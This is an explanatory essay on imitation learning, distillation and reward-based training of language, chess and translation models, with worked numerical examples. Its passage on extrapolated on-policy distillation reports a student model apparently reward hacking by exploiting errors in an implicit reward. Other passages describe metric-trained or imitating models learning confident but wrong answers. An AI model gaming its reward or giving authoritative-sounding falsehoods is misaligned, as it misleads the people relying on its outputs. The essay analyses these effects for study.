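Here ρ is the demonstrator's expertise in that situation, between 0 and 1. It depends on how well a list of numbers describing the demonstrator's skills matches another list describing what the situation requires. Training adjusts the ideal policy and both lists to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, then keeps the ideal policy and discards the estimated noise. If every ρ is set to 1, the method becomes behavioural cloning.

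ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, which included simulated grids, robot control and chess endgames. Its final reward was 7% higher on average and up to 60% higher.

ILEED receives no information about which actions are good. It assumes that unskilled people act at random, so it can rate consistent players as skilled even when they choose badly. In the earlier example, one player chooses A 20% of the time and the other chooses it 60% of the time. No single ideal policy fits both, because the first prefers B and the second prefers A. If their choices in this one position are the only data, the best fit treats the first player as skilled and the second as guessing. The learned policy then chooses A at most 20% of the time and earns between 0.5 and 0.6, less than the 0.7 from ordinary imitation. With more positions, ILEED could combine evidence about each player, but it would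 still treat a player's consistent weakness as skill.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) allows for bad actions that follow a pattern. It treats the data as a mixture of actions from a good policy and a bad one, in proportions that differ between demonstrators. A classifier's predictions of which demonstrator produced each action help to sort the actions into two groups.

Suppose 90% of one demonstrator's actions are good and 10% of another's are, and both supply the same amount of data. A good action then comes from the first demonstrator 90% of the time, and a bad one only 10% of the time. But the data would look exactly the same if the good and bad actions were swapped, making the first demonstrator the one with 10% good actions. Pan and colleagues therefore add a little outside information about quality by asking an expert to check a few actions. They used five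 checks in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well.

The method then turns the estimated quality of an action into a reward and lets the policy practise in the environment. In one test, six demonstrators controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and between 10% and 90% of each one's actions came from a well-trained policy. The new method earned an average reward of 6,085, compared with 1,428 for ILEED and 1,342 for behavioural cloning, neither of which practises in the environment. Generative adversarial imitation learning also practises but earned only 1,387 from the same data, so practice alone does not explain the difference. It earned 5,660 when given only the good actions. The new method therefore succeeded mainly by finding the good behaviour in the data, rather than by going far beyond it.

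Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, use more outside information. They argue that behavioural cloning can beat its demonstrators only by predicting their actions as well as possible. Choosing the most probable move is one such prediction, since it minimises the number of wrong guesses. To go further, their method needs a list of costs, such as how far a simulated spacecraft lands from its target and how fast it spins. It uses a policy gradient to train a policy that does better than the demonstrations on every cost. The designers do not need to weight the costs, but they must choose them and assume that lower is better.

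### Asking for a strong player

If the data include ratings, a model can learn how players of different strengths move, and a user can ask it to play like a strong one. This would solve the problem in the two-action example. Given the stronger player's rating, the model chooses A 60% of the time and averages a reward of 0.8. Lowering the temperature then raises its reward to 1, whereas it reduced the reward to 0.5 without the rating. A rating is outside information about quality because it summarises who wins.

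Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million Lichess games, with both players' ratings placed before the moves. They represented each rating as a blend of a "weak" signal for 500 and a "strong" signal for 3000, so that nearby ratings would have similar effects. When they set Allie to play at 2500 and always choose its most probable move, it performed at only 2260 against human opponents rated about 2500.

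Allie came much closer when it could look ahead. It had also learned from the results of human games to predict the winner, and it used those predictions to compare possible continuations. With 50 simulated continuations per move, it performed at 2318 against the same group. When it kept that number as an average but simulated more continuations in positions where a human would think for longer, it performed at 2528. That version used the results of past games and the rules of chess as well as the recorded moves.

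A rating label does not always control how well a model plays. In *ChessGPT* (2023), changing the rating in the prompt barely changed the quality of the moves, possibly because the model had learned an average policy and mostly ignored the label. In *UniMaia* (2026), the model's choices shifted smoothly as the rating rose. However, its training data contained no ratings below 600, and when asked to play far below that level, it partly returned to stronger play, probably because the system was built around an existing chess engine. A label outside the range of the training data may therefore not produce play at that rating.

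Some models use the total reward of an episode as the label instead. Decision Transformer, which Zhang and colleagues cite, learns to predict actions from the reward that followed. Given a high target reward, it can do better than the best episode in its data. It is trained like an imitator, but its training data must include the reward of each episode.

### Predicting people and playing like them

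A network may compute more than its ordinary play shows. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a network to predict the next character in records of real chess games. He found that its internal activity contained estimates of the board position and the players' skill. He then derived a pattern of activity associated with higher skill. Adding it during play raised the network's win rate by a factor of up to 2.6.

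In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues more generally about GPTs, OpenAI's language models, that training on human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, mainly because predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

One of his examples is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, then the primes. A writer can choose 83 and 97, multiply them and write "8051, 83, 97". A model that has read only "8051" must factor it to predict "83" with confidence. If it cannot, and spreads its probability evenly over the 24 primes that could be the smaller factor, its cross-entropy loss is log 24, or about 3.2. If it can factor the number, the loss is close to zero. The loss therefore continues to reward improvement beyond what the writer could do given only 8051.

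This is compatible with the imitation ceiling. In the theorem, the demonstrator is whatever process produced the output, including anything the writer knew beforehand. A writer who starts with the primes always lists the correct factors, so a perfect copy matches that process without exceeding it. But the copy can find the factors from the product alone, which the writer may be unable to do. How capable the copy seems depends on whether we compare it with the finished text or with the writer facing the same question.

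Yudkowsky also points out that a model has to predict human errors. An actress can know someone well enough to reproduce their mistakes without being as prone to making them herself. The two-action example shows how prediction can require extra skill without improving play. Suppose a model has to predict one of the two players, who choose A 20% and 60% of the time, without knowing which one it is. It should first give A a probability of 40%. If the player chooses A, the chance that this is the stronger player rises to 75%, and the model should give A a probability of 50% next time. If the player chooses B, that chance falls to 33%, and the model should also give A a probability of 33% next time.

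Neither player has to make this calculation. It improves the model's predictions, but if the model plays by sampling from them, its second move still earns 0.7 on average, the same as its first. Similarly, in Abreu and colleagues' experiment, one trained network scored either about 20% or more than 80%, depending only on how it chose its answers.

Yudkowsky goes further, claiming in his essay that GPTs are trained on a harder task than being a human. One critic replied that this comparison is not well defined, because human brains also predict their sensory inputs, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to reject the argument that imitation cannot lead to abilities beyond those of the people imitated. Another critic objected that a task can reward an ability that no practical network will ever learn. Yudkowsky had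 already conceded in the essay that GPTs will not factor large numbers. His argument removes one reason to expect a limit at human level, but it does not show how far a particular network will get.

Good prediction also does not guarantee good long outputs. Another participant in the discussion, drawing on an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, described a chatbot that wrongly writes that a queen has been captured. The chatbot then continues as if this were true, which takes it further from anything a person would have written. The kart driver had the same problem of compounding errors. This problem did not prevent ChessFormer 1000 from playing well above its demonstrators' level, even though it predicted each move from text that included its own earlier moves.

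## Language models trained on the answers of stronger models

Developers often use distillation, which means training a small, cheap language model (the student) on the answers of a larger, stronger one (the teacher). The chess models pooled the choices of many weak players, whereas a student usually has one teacher that is better than it at almost everything. This raises the question of how much of the teacher's ability a student can learn from its answers.

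### Copying ChatGPT's style

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, several groups trained open models on its answers and reported results close to ChatGPT's. The developers of one model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitations of ChatGPT.

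The imitation models started as base models, which have only learned to predict text, mostly from the web. The base models were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. They were then fine-tuned, meaning their training continued on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples were ChatGPT answers that people had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from a sharing website. The largest training set held 150 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

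About 70 crowdworkers compared the copies' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends. But the ratings soon stopped rising as the training set grew.

Benchmarks gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with short answers, ChatGPT scored 31%. The copies scored as follows:

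| Training after the base model | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad set of ChatGPT answers | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

The broad set made both models worse at factual questions and did not improve their results on tests of general knowledge or programming. The narrow set closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one.

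The broad training did transfer style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the copy explained a technical point in the same layout as ChatGPT, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was wrong throughout. A crowdworker who did not know the subject could easily miss the errors. The copies also became less toxic, because they learned to decline the same kinds of request as ChatGPT.

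Cross-entropy helps to explain why the student learns style before facts. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 99 are wording and one is a year that the student would have to guess from 50 candidates. If training lowers the loss on each wording token from 1.0 to 0.3, the total loss falls by about 69. Learning the year lowers it by at most log 50, or about 3.9. Habits of wording also carry over to every other answer, while knowing one year helps with very few other questions.

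Copying may also teach a model to guess. ChatGPT can give the year of an event because it learned it in its original training. A student model that lacks this fact gets a lower loss by writing a plausible year than by writing "I don't know", because the teacher's answer contains a year. Gudibande and colleagues warn of this effect and argue that fine-tuning mostly draws out knowledge a model already has. Their broad imitation dataset was about a thousandth the size of the base models' training data.

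"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that developers should build better base models instead of collecting more imitation data. That advice fitted the models of early 2023, but the experiment tested only simple methods for collecting answers and base models that were weak even then. The improvement from 6,000 well-chosen examples suggested that distillation could work better in a limited domain.

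### Copying DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported a much more favourable result. The company's R1 model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, a skill it acquired largely through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used R1 and related models to produce about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them worked solutions to reasoning problems. It then fine-tuned several smaller open models on these examples, without using reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

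For comparison, DeepSeek took a base model with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B, and trained it by reinforcement learning directly, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. The student that started from the same base model did better on every test:

| Test | R1, the teacher | 32B student of R1 | 32B model trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
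| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

Even a student with 7 billion parameters beat the larger reward-trained model on AIME, with 55.5%, although it scored lower on science and programming.

This success differs from the ChatGPT copies in at least three ways. First, R1's examples contain the working as well as the answer. A student shown only that 17 × 24 = 408 has to memorise the result or find the method itself. If the teacher also writes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408, a student that knows small sums can predict each step from the ones before it, and the same procedure works for other numbers. Working helps much less with an isolated fact, such as who played a role in a television series, because it can't be calculated.

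The base model was also much stronger. Qwen's developers trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, compared with about one trillion for the LLaMA models trained to imitate ChatGPT, so it had more abilities for fine-tuning to bring out. Most of the fine-tuning examples also came from the same few domains as the tests. DeepSeek did not vary these factors one at a time, so its results do not show how much each contributed.

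DeepSeek also discarded reasoning samples with wrong answers. This can raise the imitation ceiling, because the student copies only the teacher's correct answers. Suppose a teacher solves a problem in 80% of its attempts, and the developers keep only those. A student that copied them exactly would beat the teacher on that problem, because the answer checker had removed the teacher's mistakes. DeepSeek's students all stayed below R1, so none of them needed the higher ceiling.

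While a student is below its teacher's level, copying can therefore be the better use of computing power. A reward-trained model has to find good solutions by trial and error, and each attempt may return a single number. A 5,000-token worked solution gives the student a target at every token. In their tests of realisability, Zhang and colleagues found that a base model needed far fewer samples to learn from a reward-trained version of itself than from the reward training.

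The comparison leaves out the training of the teacher, R1, which has nearly 700 billion parameters. A longer reinforcement learning run on the 32B model might also have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current level would still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

R1's students can also match their teacher more closely in accuracy than in style, the reverse of copying style without substance. Zhang and colleagues compared a later version of R1 with an 8-billion-parameter student that DeepSeek had trained on its answers, using 840 responses from each to AIME problems. The share of responses containing "wait", which often marks a change of mind, differed by 29 percentage points, and the distribution of response lengths also differed. Accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. A distance between two policies, such as KL divergence, counts differences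 in wording that may not affect the reward.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

A student trained on R1's solutions sees only R1's reasoning, much as the kart policy saw only images from the human's own laps. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and the teacher scores each token. This resembles DAgger, except that the teacher supplies probabilities instead of corrected actions.

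For a prompt x, write π for the student's policy and π_T for the teacher's. The loss is

L = E[log π(y|x) − log π_T(y|x)],

where E stands for the average over answers y that the student writes. This is the KL divergence KL(π‖π_T). Ordinary distillation minimises KL(π_T‖π), the same quantity with the two policies swapped, because it averages over the teacher's answers.

Training lowers the loss by giving each token the student writes a credit, log π_T − log π, where π_T and π are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give that token. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, the credit is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.6, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gave it 10% and the teacher gives it 40%, the credit is +1.4. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning beyond Teacher* that practitioners usually simplify the calculation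 by ignoring a token's effect on the scores of later tokens.

The order of the two policies in the divergence matters when the student cannot match the teacher. Suppose a teacher correctly solves a problem by method A 49.5% of the time and by method B 49.5% of the time, and is wrong the other 1%. A limited student can learn only one of two policies. The mixture uses A, B and a wrong answer equally often, so it is wrong a third of the time. The specialist uses A 98% of the time, B 1% and a wrong answer 1%. Ordinary distillation selects the mixture, with a divergence of 0.36 against 1.59 for the specialist, because the specialist almost never uses B. On-policy distillation gives 0.91 for the mixture and 0.63 for the specialist, so it selects the specialist.

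Yang and colleagues compared the two methods with a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7% on four sets of competition mathematics problems. A 4-billion-parameter student began at 15.4%. Training on the teacher's solutions raised its score to 35.1%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 42.6%. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the figures were 8.8%, 13.5% and 23.1%. These gains fit the earlier finding that online imitation helps most when the student cannot represent the teacher.

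Part of this training goes into matching the teacher's style. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) analysed 8,192 mathematics answers and found that teacher and student disagreed, on average, 3.5 times as much over a token of wording or formatting as over a number, operator or other mathematical token. The size of the disagreement sets the size of the update, so style tokens produce larger updates on average. Mathematical tokens were about eight times as common, though, so by a rough count they still accounted for about twice as much of the total update.

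### Passing the teacher

If on-policy distillation reaches its minimum, the student equals the teacher. To aim higher, Yang and colleagues rewrote the loss using a third model, the reference π_ref. Adding and subtracting log π_ref shows that minimising L is the same as maximising

E[log(π_T/π_ref)] − KL(π‖π_ref).

The first term acts as a reward. It is high for answers that the teacher gives more often than the reference does. The second term penalises the student for moving away from the reference. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a number λ, and the best policy is then proportional to

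π_ref × (π_T/π_ref)^λ.

At λ = 1 this is the teacher, and above 1 it lies beyond the teacher on the line from the reference. The method is called ExOPD (extrapolated on-policy distillation).

For example, suppose a model gives the correct next step a probability of 30% before reinforcement learning and 60% afterwards. With the earlier version as the reference, λ = 1.25 sets a target of 67%, and λ = 2 sets one of 84%. If reinforcement learning had wrongly lowered the probability from 30% to 20%, λ = 1.25 would lower it further, to 18%. ExOPD therefore exaggerates the changes between the two models, which helps if most of them were improvements. The calculation resembles the temperature setting in the chess models, and if the reference gave every output the same probability, λ = 1.25 would be equivalent to a temperature of 1/1.25 = 0.8.

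In the most favourable test, the teacher was a copy of the 4-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had improved from 15.4% to 46.0% on the four mathematics sets. Plain on-policy distillation raised the student's score to 46.5%. ExOPD with λ = 1.25 raised it to 48.0% in 50 steps, whereas another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's score to only 46.9%. A single student distilled from two specialist teachers also beat each in its own field, scoring 47.7% against 46.0% in mathematics and 62.0% against 61.2% in programming.

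At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and accuracy fell. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was exploiting errors in the reward, since the ratio π_T/π_ref can be very large for a token just because the reference almost never uses it. This would be reward hacking, even though no one designed an explicit reward. Answers also grew longer as λ rose.

Extrapolation did not lift small students past much larger teachers. ExOPD raised the 4-billion-parameter student from 42.6% to 45.3%, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher scored 59.7%. Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, tried to make extrapolation more reliable by limiting how far the target can move from the teacher at each token. If the KL divergence is limited to 1, the target can give at most 25% probability to a group of tokens that the teacher gives 0.1% in total. Their 4-billion-parameter student, initially a base model,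 scored 47.2%, compared with 27.6% for plain on-policy distillation and 32.1% for ExOPD. Its 8-billion-parameter teacher scored 77.8%. In another pairing, ExOPD scored 33.8%, below plain on-policy distillation at 38.9%. Fang, Wang and Pei ran each configuration only once, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

The strongest result comes from Fang, Zhong and colleagues. Their student had 8 billion parameters and had already been through post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Their method compares the current student with its base model to see which tokens post-training made more or less likely. The size of that change sets the size of the update, and the teacher only determines whether the update is kept. If post-training made a token more likely and the teacher also favours it, training reinforces it further. If the teacher's preference doesn't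 match the change, training skips the update.

This student averaged 76.1% on six sets of mathematics problems, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8%. The lead is small and applies only to mathematics. Some of the student's ability also came from its earlier learning, which the method deliberately amplifies. The result shows that a teacher can help a smaller model outscore the teacher. This is consistent with the ceiling on exact copying, because the method no longer trains the student to match the teacher's policy.

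Students outperform their teachers more often when the two are closely related. *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026) reports tests in which the teacher was built from the same model as the student. For three of four models, the student scored higher than the teacher in both mathematics and programming. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, for example, the student scored 59.3% in mathematics and the teacher 57.2%. For the fourth model, the two were level in mathematics and the teacher scored slightly higher in programming.

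### When the rules change

Test scores in a familiar domain do not show whether a student has learned a method or a set of habits. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) examined this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* by changing the rules after training. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the usual name for imitation in language models, and RL is reinforcement learning.

They used an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts both text and images. In a card game, it had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. During training the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, while in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions during training, and as left and right in the test. The prompt stated the rule each time. With text inputs, the scores under the new rules were:

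| Task | Before further training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Versions with images showed the same pattern. When training used only black suits and the test used red ones, reinforcement learning raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2%, and imitation lowered it to 13.7%.

The title somewhat overstates the result. The reward-trained model still failed 85% of the card games under the new rules. Reinforcement learning also started from a model that had already been trained by imitation. Without that training, the model did not follow the required answer format well enough to learn anything from the reward.

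Imitation can disturb a model more than reinforcement learning does, which may be because it pushes harder towards outputs the model is unlikely to produce. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes imitation as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward, in which an output that matches the demonstration earns 1/π, where π is the probability the model gave it, and every other output earns nothing. If a correct answer would earn a reward of 1 in ordinary reinforcement learning, imitation pushes the model towards it twice as hard when the model gives it a probability of 50%, and 100 times as hard when the probability is 1%. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens existing behaviour, while imitation can force the model towards behaviour that is foreign to it. One remedy the paper describes removes the extra weight by multiplying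 each token's loss by the token's probability, and its developers report better generalisation.

The source of the demonstrations also affects how well students generalise and how much they forget. Zhang and colleagues tested students on unfamiliar versions of Countdown, the number puzzle from their realisability experiments. Students that had copied a reward-trained version of themselves did almost as well as that version, and in a separate test on school mathematics they forgot little of what they already knew. Students that had learned from a source they could not represent generalised much worse and forgot more.

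More varied training data can also remove much of the difference. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) revisited the card game, along with the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. If every training prompt states the same rule, a model can ignore it and still copy the answers perfectly. Varying the instructions made the model use them, and adding worked reasoning helped it with harder puzzles. With both changes, imitation matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines. Chu and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence about copying a narrow set of answers than about imitation in general.

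### Teacher, student or data

A student model's score can be limited by the teacher's ability, the student's capacity or the coverage of the training data. Changing one at a time helps to identify which. For the models trained to imitate ChatGPT, the main limit on factual questions was coverage. Accuracy fell when a base model was trained on tens of thousands of general conversations, but rose when the same model was trained on 6,000 relevant examples. Capacity also mattered, since the larger base model did better with either dataset.

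In the mathematics experiments, the student's ability was usually what limited the results. Fang, Zhong and colleagues trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter student with two teachers. It reached 52.6% with a teacher that scored 62.0%, and 53.1% with one that scored 73.8%, so a teacher almost 12 points better raised the student's score by only half a point. Larger students scored higher when DeepSeek trained them on R1's examples. Models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 28.9%, 55.5%, 69.7% and 72.6% on AIME.

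A stronger teacher can even be a worse choice. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found that, in distillation during a model's original training on text, further strengthening the teacher sometimes weakened the student, while teachers weaker than the student could still improve it. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the best source of feedback changed with the student's size. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, it was a copy of the student that had seen a correct solution, but larger outside models became competitive when the student had 1.7 billion.

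Once the student can represent the teacher and the data cover the task, plain distillation stops at about the teacher's level, as in Yang and colleagues' test with two models of the same size. The methods that exceeded that level added information that the teacher's answers do not contain, such as how reinforcement learning had changed the teacher or how earlier training had changed the student. Neither signal involves checking whether an answer is correct, so both can amplify a mistake as easily as an improvement.

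## Machine translation trained on its evaluation score

A student model that copies a teacher's answers does not learn whether those answers are right. Machine translation has had an automatic measure of success since 2002, when Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference, a human translation of the same text. But researchers trained most neural translation models only to predict the next word of the reference, and used BLEU to compare the finished models. Several groups later tried training on the score itself, and some also asked people whether the translations had improved.

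### Next-word prediction and BLEU

To calculate BLEU, a program lists every run of one, two, three and four words in the model's translation. For each length, it finds the share of runs that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, with a penalty for translations that are too short. Researchers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

BLEU has no useful gradient, for the same reason that a count of correct answers has none. A small change to the model's parameters usually doesn't change the words it chooses, so its score stays the same.

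Cross-entropy has a usable gradient, but it doesn't measure the same thing as BLEU. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) describes a problem called exposure bias, which the kart policy also had. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct earlier words, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier words, which may be wrong.

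Cross-entropy also doesn't measure how bad a wrong translation is, as Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) point out in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*. If a model gives the reference translation a probability of 30%, its loss is −log 0.3, or about 1.2, whether the other 70% goes to near misses or to nonsense, although near misses would earn a much higher BLEU score.

BLEU was designed for whole test sets and works poorly on single sentences, where it is zero if no run of four words matches. Wu and colleagues therefore trained on a similar score they called GLEU. It is the total number of matching runs of one to four words, divided by the number of such runs in the translation or in the reference, whichever is larger.

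Suppose the reference is "the court did not approve the sale", which contains 22 such runs. The translation "the court did approve the sale" matches 12 of them and scores 12/22 = 0.55, although it reverses the meaning. "The judges refused to allow the sale" matches only 4 and scores 0.18, although it is roughly right. These scoring errors may balance out when researchers compare two systems on thousands of sentences. But a model trained on the score can learn to make more of the translation errors that the score misses.

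### The policy gradient

The score of a single translation has no gradient, but the model's average score does. Let p(y) be the probability that the policy gives translation y of a certain sentence, and let r(y) be the score of that translation. The expected score is

J = Σ p(y) r(y).

The scores in this sum are fixed numbers. A change to the parameters affects only the probabilities, which vary smoothly. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the parameters gives

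∇J = Σ r(y) ∇p(y).

This sum runs over every possible translation, so no computer can work it out directly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^40 strings of ten words. Sampling can estimate a sum of this size, but only if each term is weighted by its probability p(y). The chain rule supplies the missing weight. Since ∇log p = ∇p/p, it follows that ∇p = p ∇log p, and therefore

∇J = Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log p(y) = E[r(y) ∇log p(y)],

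where E is the average over translations sampled from the policy. To estimate the gradient, the model writes a translation, a program scores it, and training multiplies the gradient of the translation's log probability by the score. This is the policy gradient, and the basic algorithm that uses it is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992.

REINFORCE requires only the value of the score, r(y), and not its gradient, so the score could come from a formula, a program or a person. In Go, for example, it can be the result of a game. The other factor, ∇log p(y), is computed from the model. The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, and imitation already computes the gradient of that sum for the reference translation. REINFORCE computes the same gradient for the model's own translation and weights it by the score.

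### Baselines and variance

Suppose a model can produce two translations of a sentence, A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4. A single parameter z, called the logit, sets the probability of A to p = 1/(1 + e^−z). The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p) = 0.16. The expected score is 0.4 + 0.2p, so its slope with respect to z is 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.032. Raising z therefore makes A more likely and improves the expected score.

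REINFORCE estimates this slope from samples. The slope of log p with respect to z is 1 − p = 0.8 for A, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −p = −0.2 for B. A single sample therefore gives one of two estimates:

- A, with probability 0.2, gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
- B, with probability 0.8, gives 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08.

The average update is 0.2 × 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.032, which is correct. But the model samples B four times out of five, and each time the update makes B more likely, although B is the worse translation. Every score is positive, so training reinforces whatever the model produces. The variance of the estimate is 0.050.

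Subtracting a baseline from the score reduces this noise. The mean score here is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44. After subtracting it, A's score becomes 0.16 and B's becomes −0.04. Sampling A now gives an estimate of 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.128, and sampling B gives −0.04 × (−0.2) = 0.008. Both estimates are now positive, so either sample raises A's probability. The expected value of the estimate is still 0.032, but its variance falls to 0.0023, about 1/22 of its earlier value. Reducing the standard error to the size of the slope now takes two or three samples instead of 49.

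A constant baseline b never changes the average, because the term it adds is

b Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = b Σ ∇p(y) = b ∇(Σ p(y)) = 0.

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their sum has a slope of zero. The same argument holds for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled translation. The mean is convenient but not always the best choice. In this example, a baseline of 0.56 would give exactly 0.032 from either sample.

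Wu and colleagues estimated the mean score from 15 translations sampled for the same sentence. Ranzato and colleagues used one sample per sentence and trained a simple linear model to predict the final score from the network's internal state at each word. Training made the chosen word more likely if the actual score was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower.

### Why MIXER starts from imitation

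A baseline does not help if the model almost never produces a good translation. In the two-translation example, if A had a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.2, the slope would be only 0.00002 and the model would need 10,000 attempts on average to produce A once. An untrained translation model is far less likely still to produce a good translation, because it chooses each word almost at random from thousands. When Ranzato and colleagues tried REINFORCE from a random start, it never converged in a reasonable time.

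Their solution, MIXER (Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce), begins with imitation and introduces the score gradually:

1. The model trains on the references with cross-entropy.
2. For each sentence, cross-entropy continues to train all but the last two or three words. The model writes those words itself, a program scores the whole sentence, and REINFORCE trains the model's choices.
3. The model takes over another two or three words, and training continues. This step repeats until the model writes the whole sentence and only REINFORCE remains.

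Imitation makes the search much smaller. Ranzato and colleagues measure a model's uncertainty by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of words it is choosing among at each step. Perplexity is about 10,000 for an untrained model and 50 for a good one trained on one of their datasets. Over ten words, training therefore reduces the effective number of choices from 10^40 to about 10^17. This is still far too many to try, but the samples are now close enough to the reference for the score to separate better attempts from worse ones.

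Ranzato and colleagues tested MIXER on about 153,000 pairs of German and English sentences from TED talk subtitles, and on two other tasks. They compared it with ordinary cross-entropy and with Data as Demonstrator, a method that sometimes gives the model its own previous word during training but always asks it to predict the next word of the reference. In each case, the model simply chose its most probable word at every step. The scores were:

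| Task and score | Cross-entropy | Data as Demonstrator | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Writing headlines (ROUGE-2) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| Captioning images (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

In translation, Data as Demonstrator achieved about four fifths of MIXER's gain without using BLEU in training, so much of that gain may have come from practice with the model's own words. However, Data as Demonstrator can teach the model to repeat words. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is "walk" again. DAgger would ask the demonstrator how to continue from the model's own words, but Ranzato and colleagues say that finding the best next word is generally intractable for text. MIXER avoids the problem because it scores the model's finished sentence. For headlines, Data as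 Demonstrator did worse than cross-entropy, while MIXER did much better.

The results for headline generation also depended on which score the model was trained on. ROUGE-2 measures how many of the reference's two-word sequences appear in the output. A model trained on ROUGE-2 had a BLEU score of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for one trained with cross-entropy and 9.32 for one trained on BLEU. Optimising one measure of word overlap had made another worse. These results did not show which headlines people would prefer.

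### Other ways to train on a score

REINFORCE gives the right gradient on average but can need many samples. Other methods reduce the noise by changing what the model optimises.

Minimum risk training considers only a limited set of candidate translations. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, describe it as rescaling the model's probabilities so that they add up to 1 over the candidates:

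q(y) = p(y) / Σ p(y′), with the sum over candidates y′.

Training then maximises the average score Σ q(y) r(y). Once the candidates are fixed, its gradient can be computed exactly, without sampling, because the set is small. Suppose the candidates are A and B from the earlier example, but the model gives them probabilities of only 0.02 and 0.08. After rescaling, these become 0.2 and 0.8, and the slope for choosing A over B is again 0.032. But this objective ignores the other 90% of the model's probability, so the model can improve on it without producing good translations more often overall.

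Direct loss minimisation, the method of Song and colleagues, finds the model's top-ranked output twice, once using the model's scores alone and once after adding a small multiple of the task loss to them. It then estimates the gradient of the expected loss by dividing the difference between the two outputs' score gradients by that multiple. If the multiple is very small, the two outputs are usually identical and contribute nothing, while the few pairs that differ contribute a great deal, which makes the estimate noisy. A larger multiple reduces the noise but makes the estimate less accurate on average.

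A learned surrogate is a network trained to approximate the score, such as Patel's approximation of edit distance. It provides a gradient directly, but any error in the approximation also affects the gradient.

| Method | What it needs | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Sampled outputs and their scores | None with a suitable baseline | High, but a baseline can reduce it |
| Minimum risk training | Probabilities and scores for a set of candidates | Ignores outputs outside the set | None once the set is fixed |
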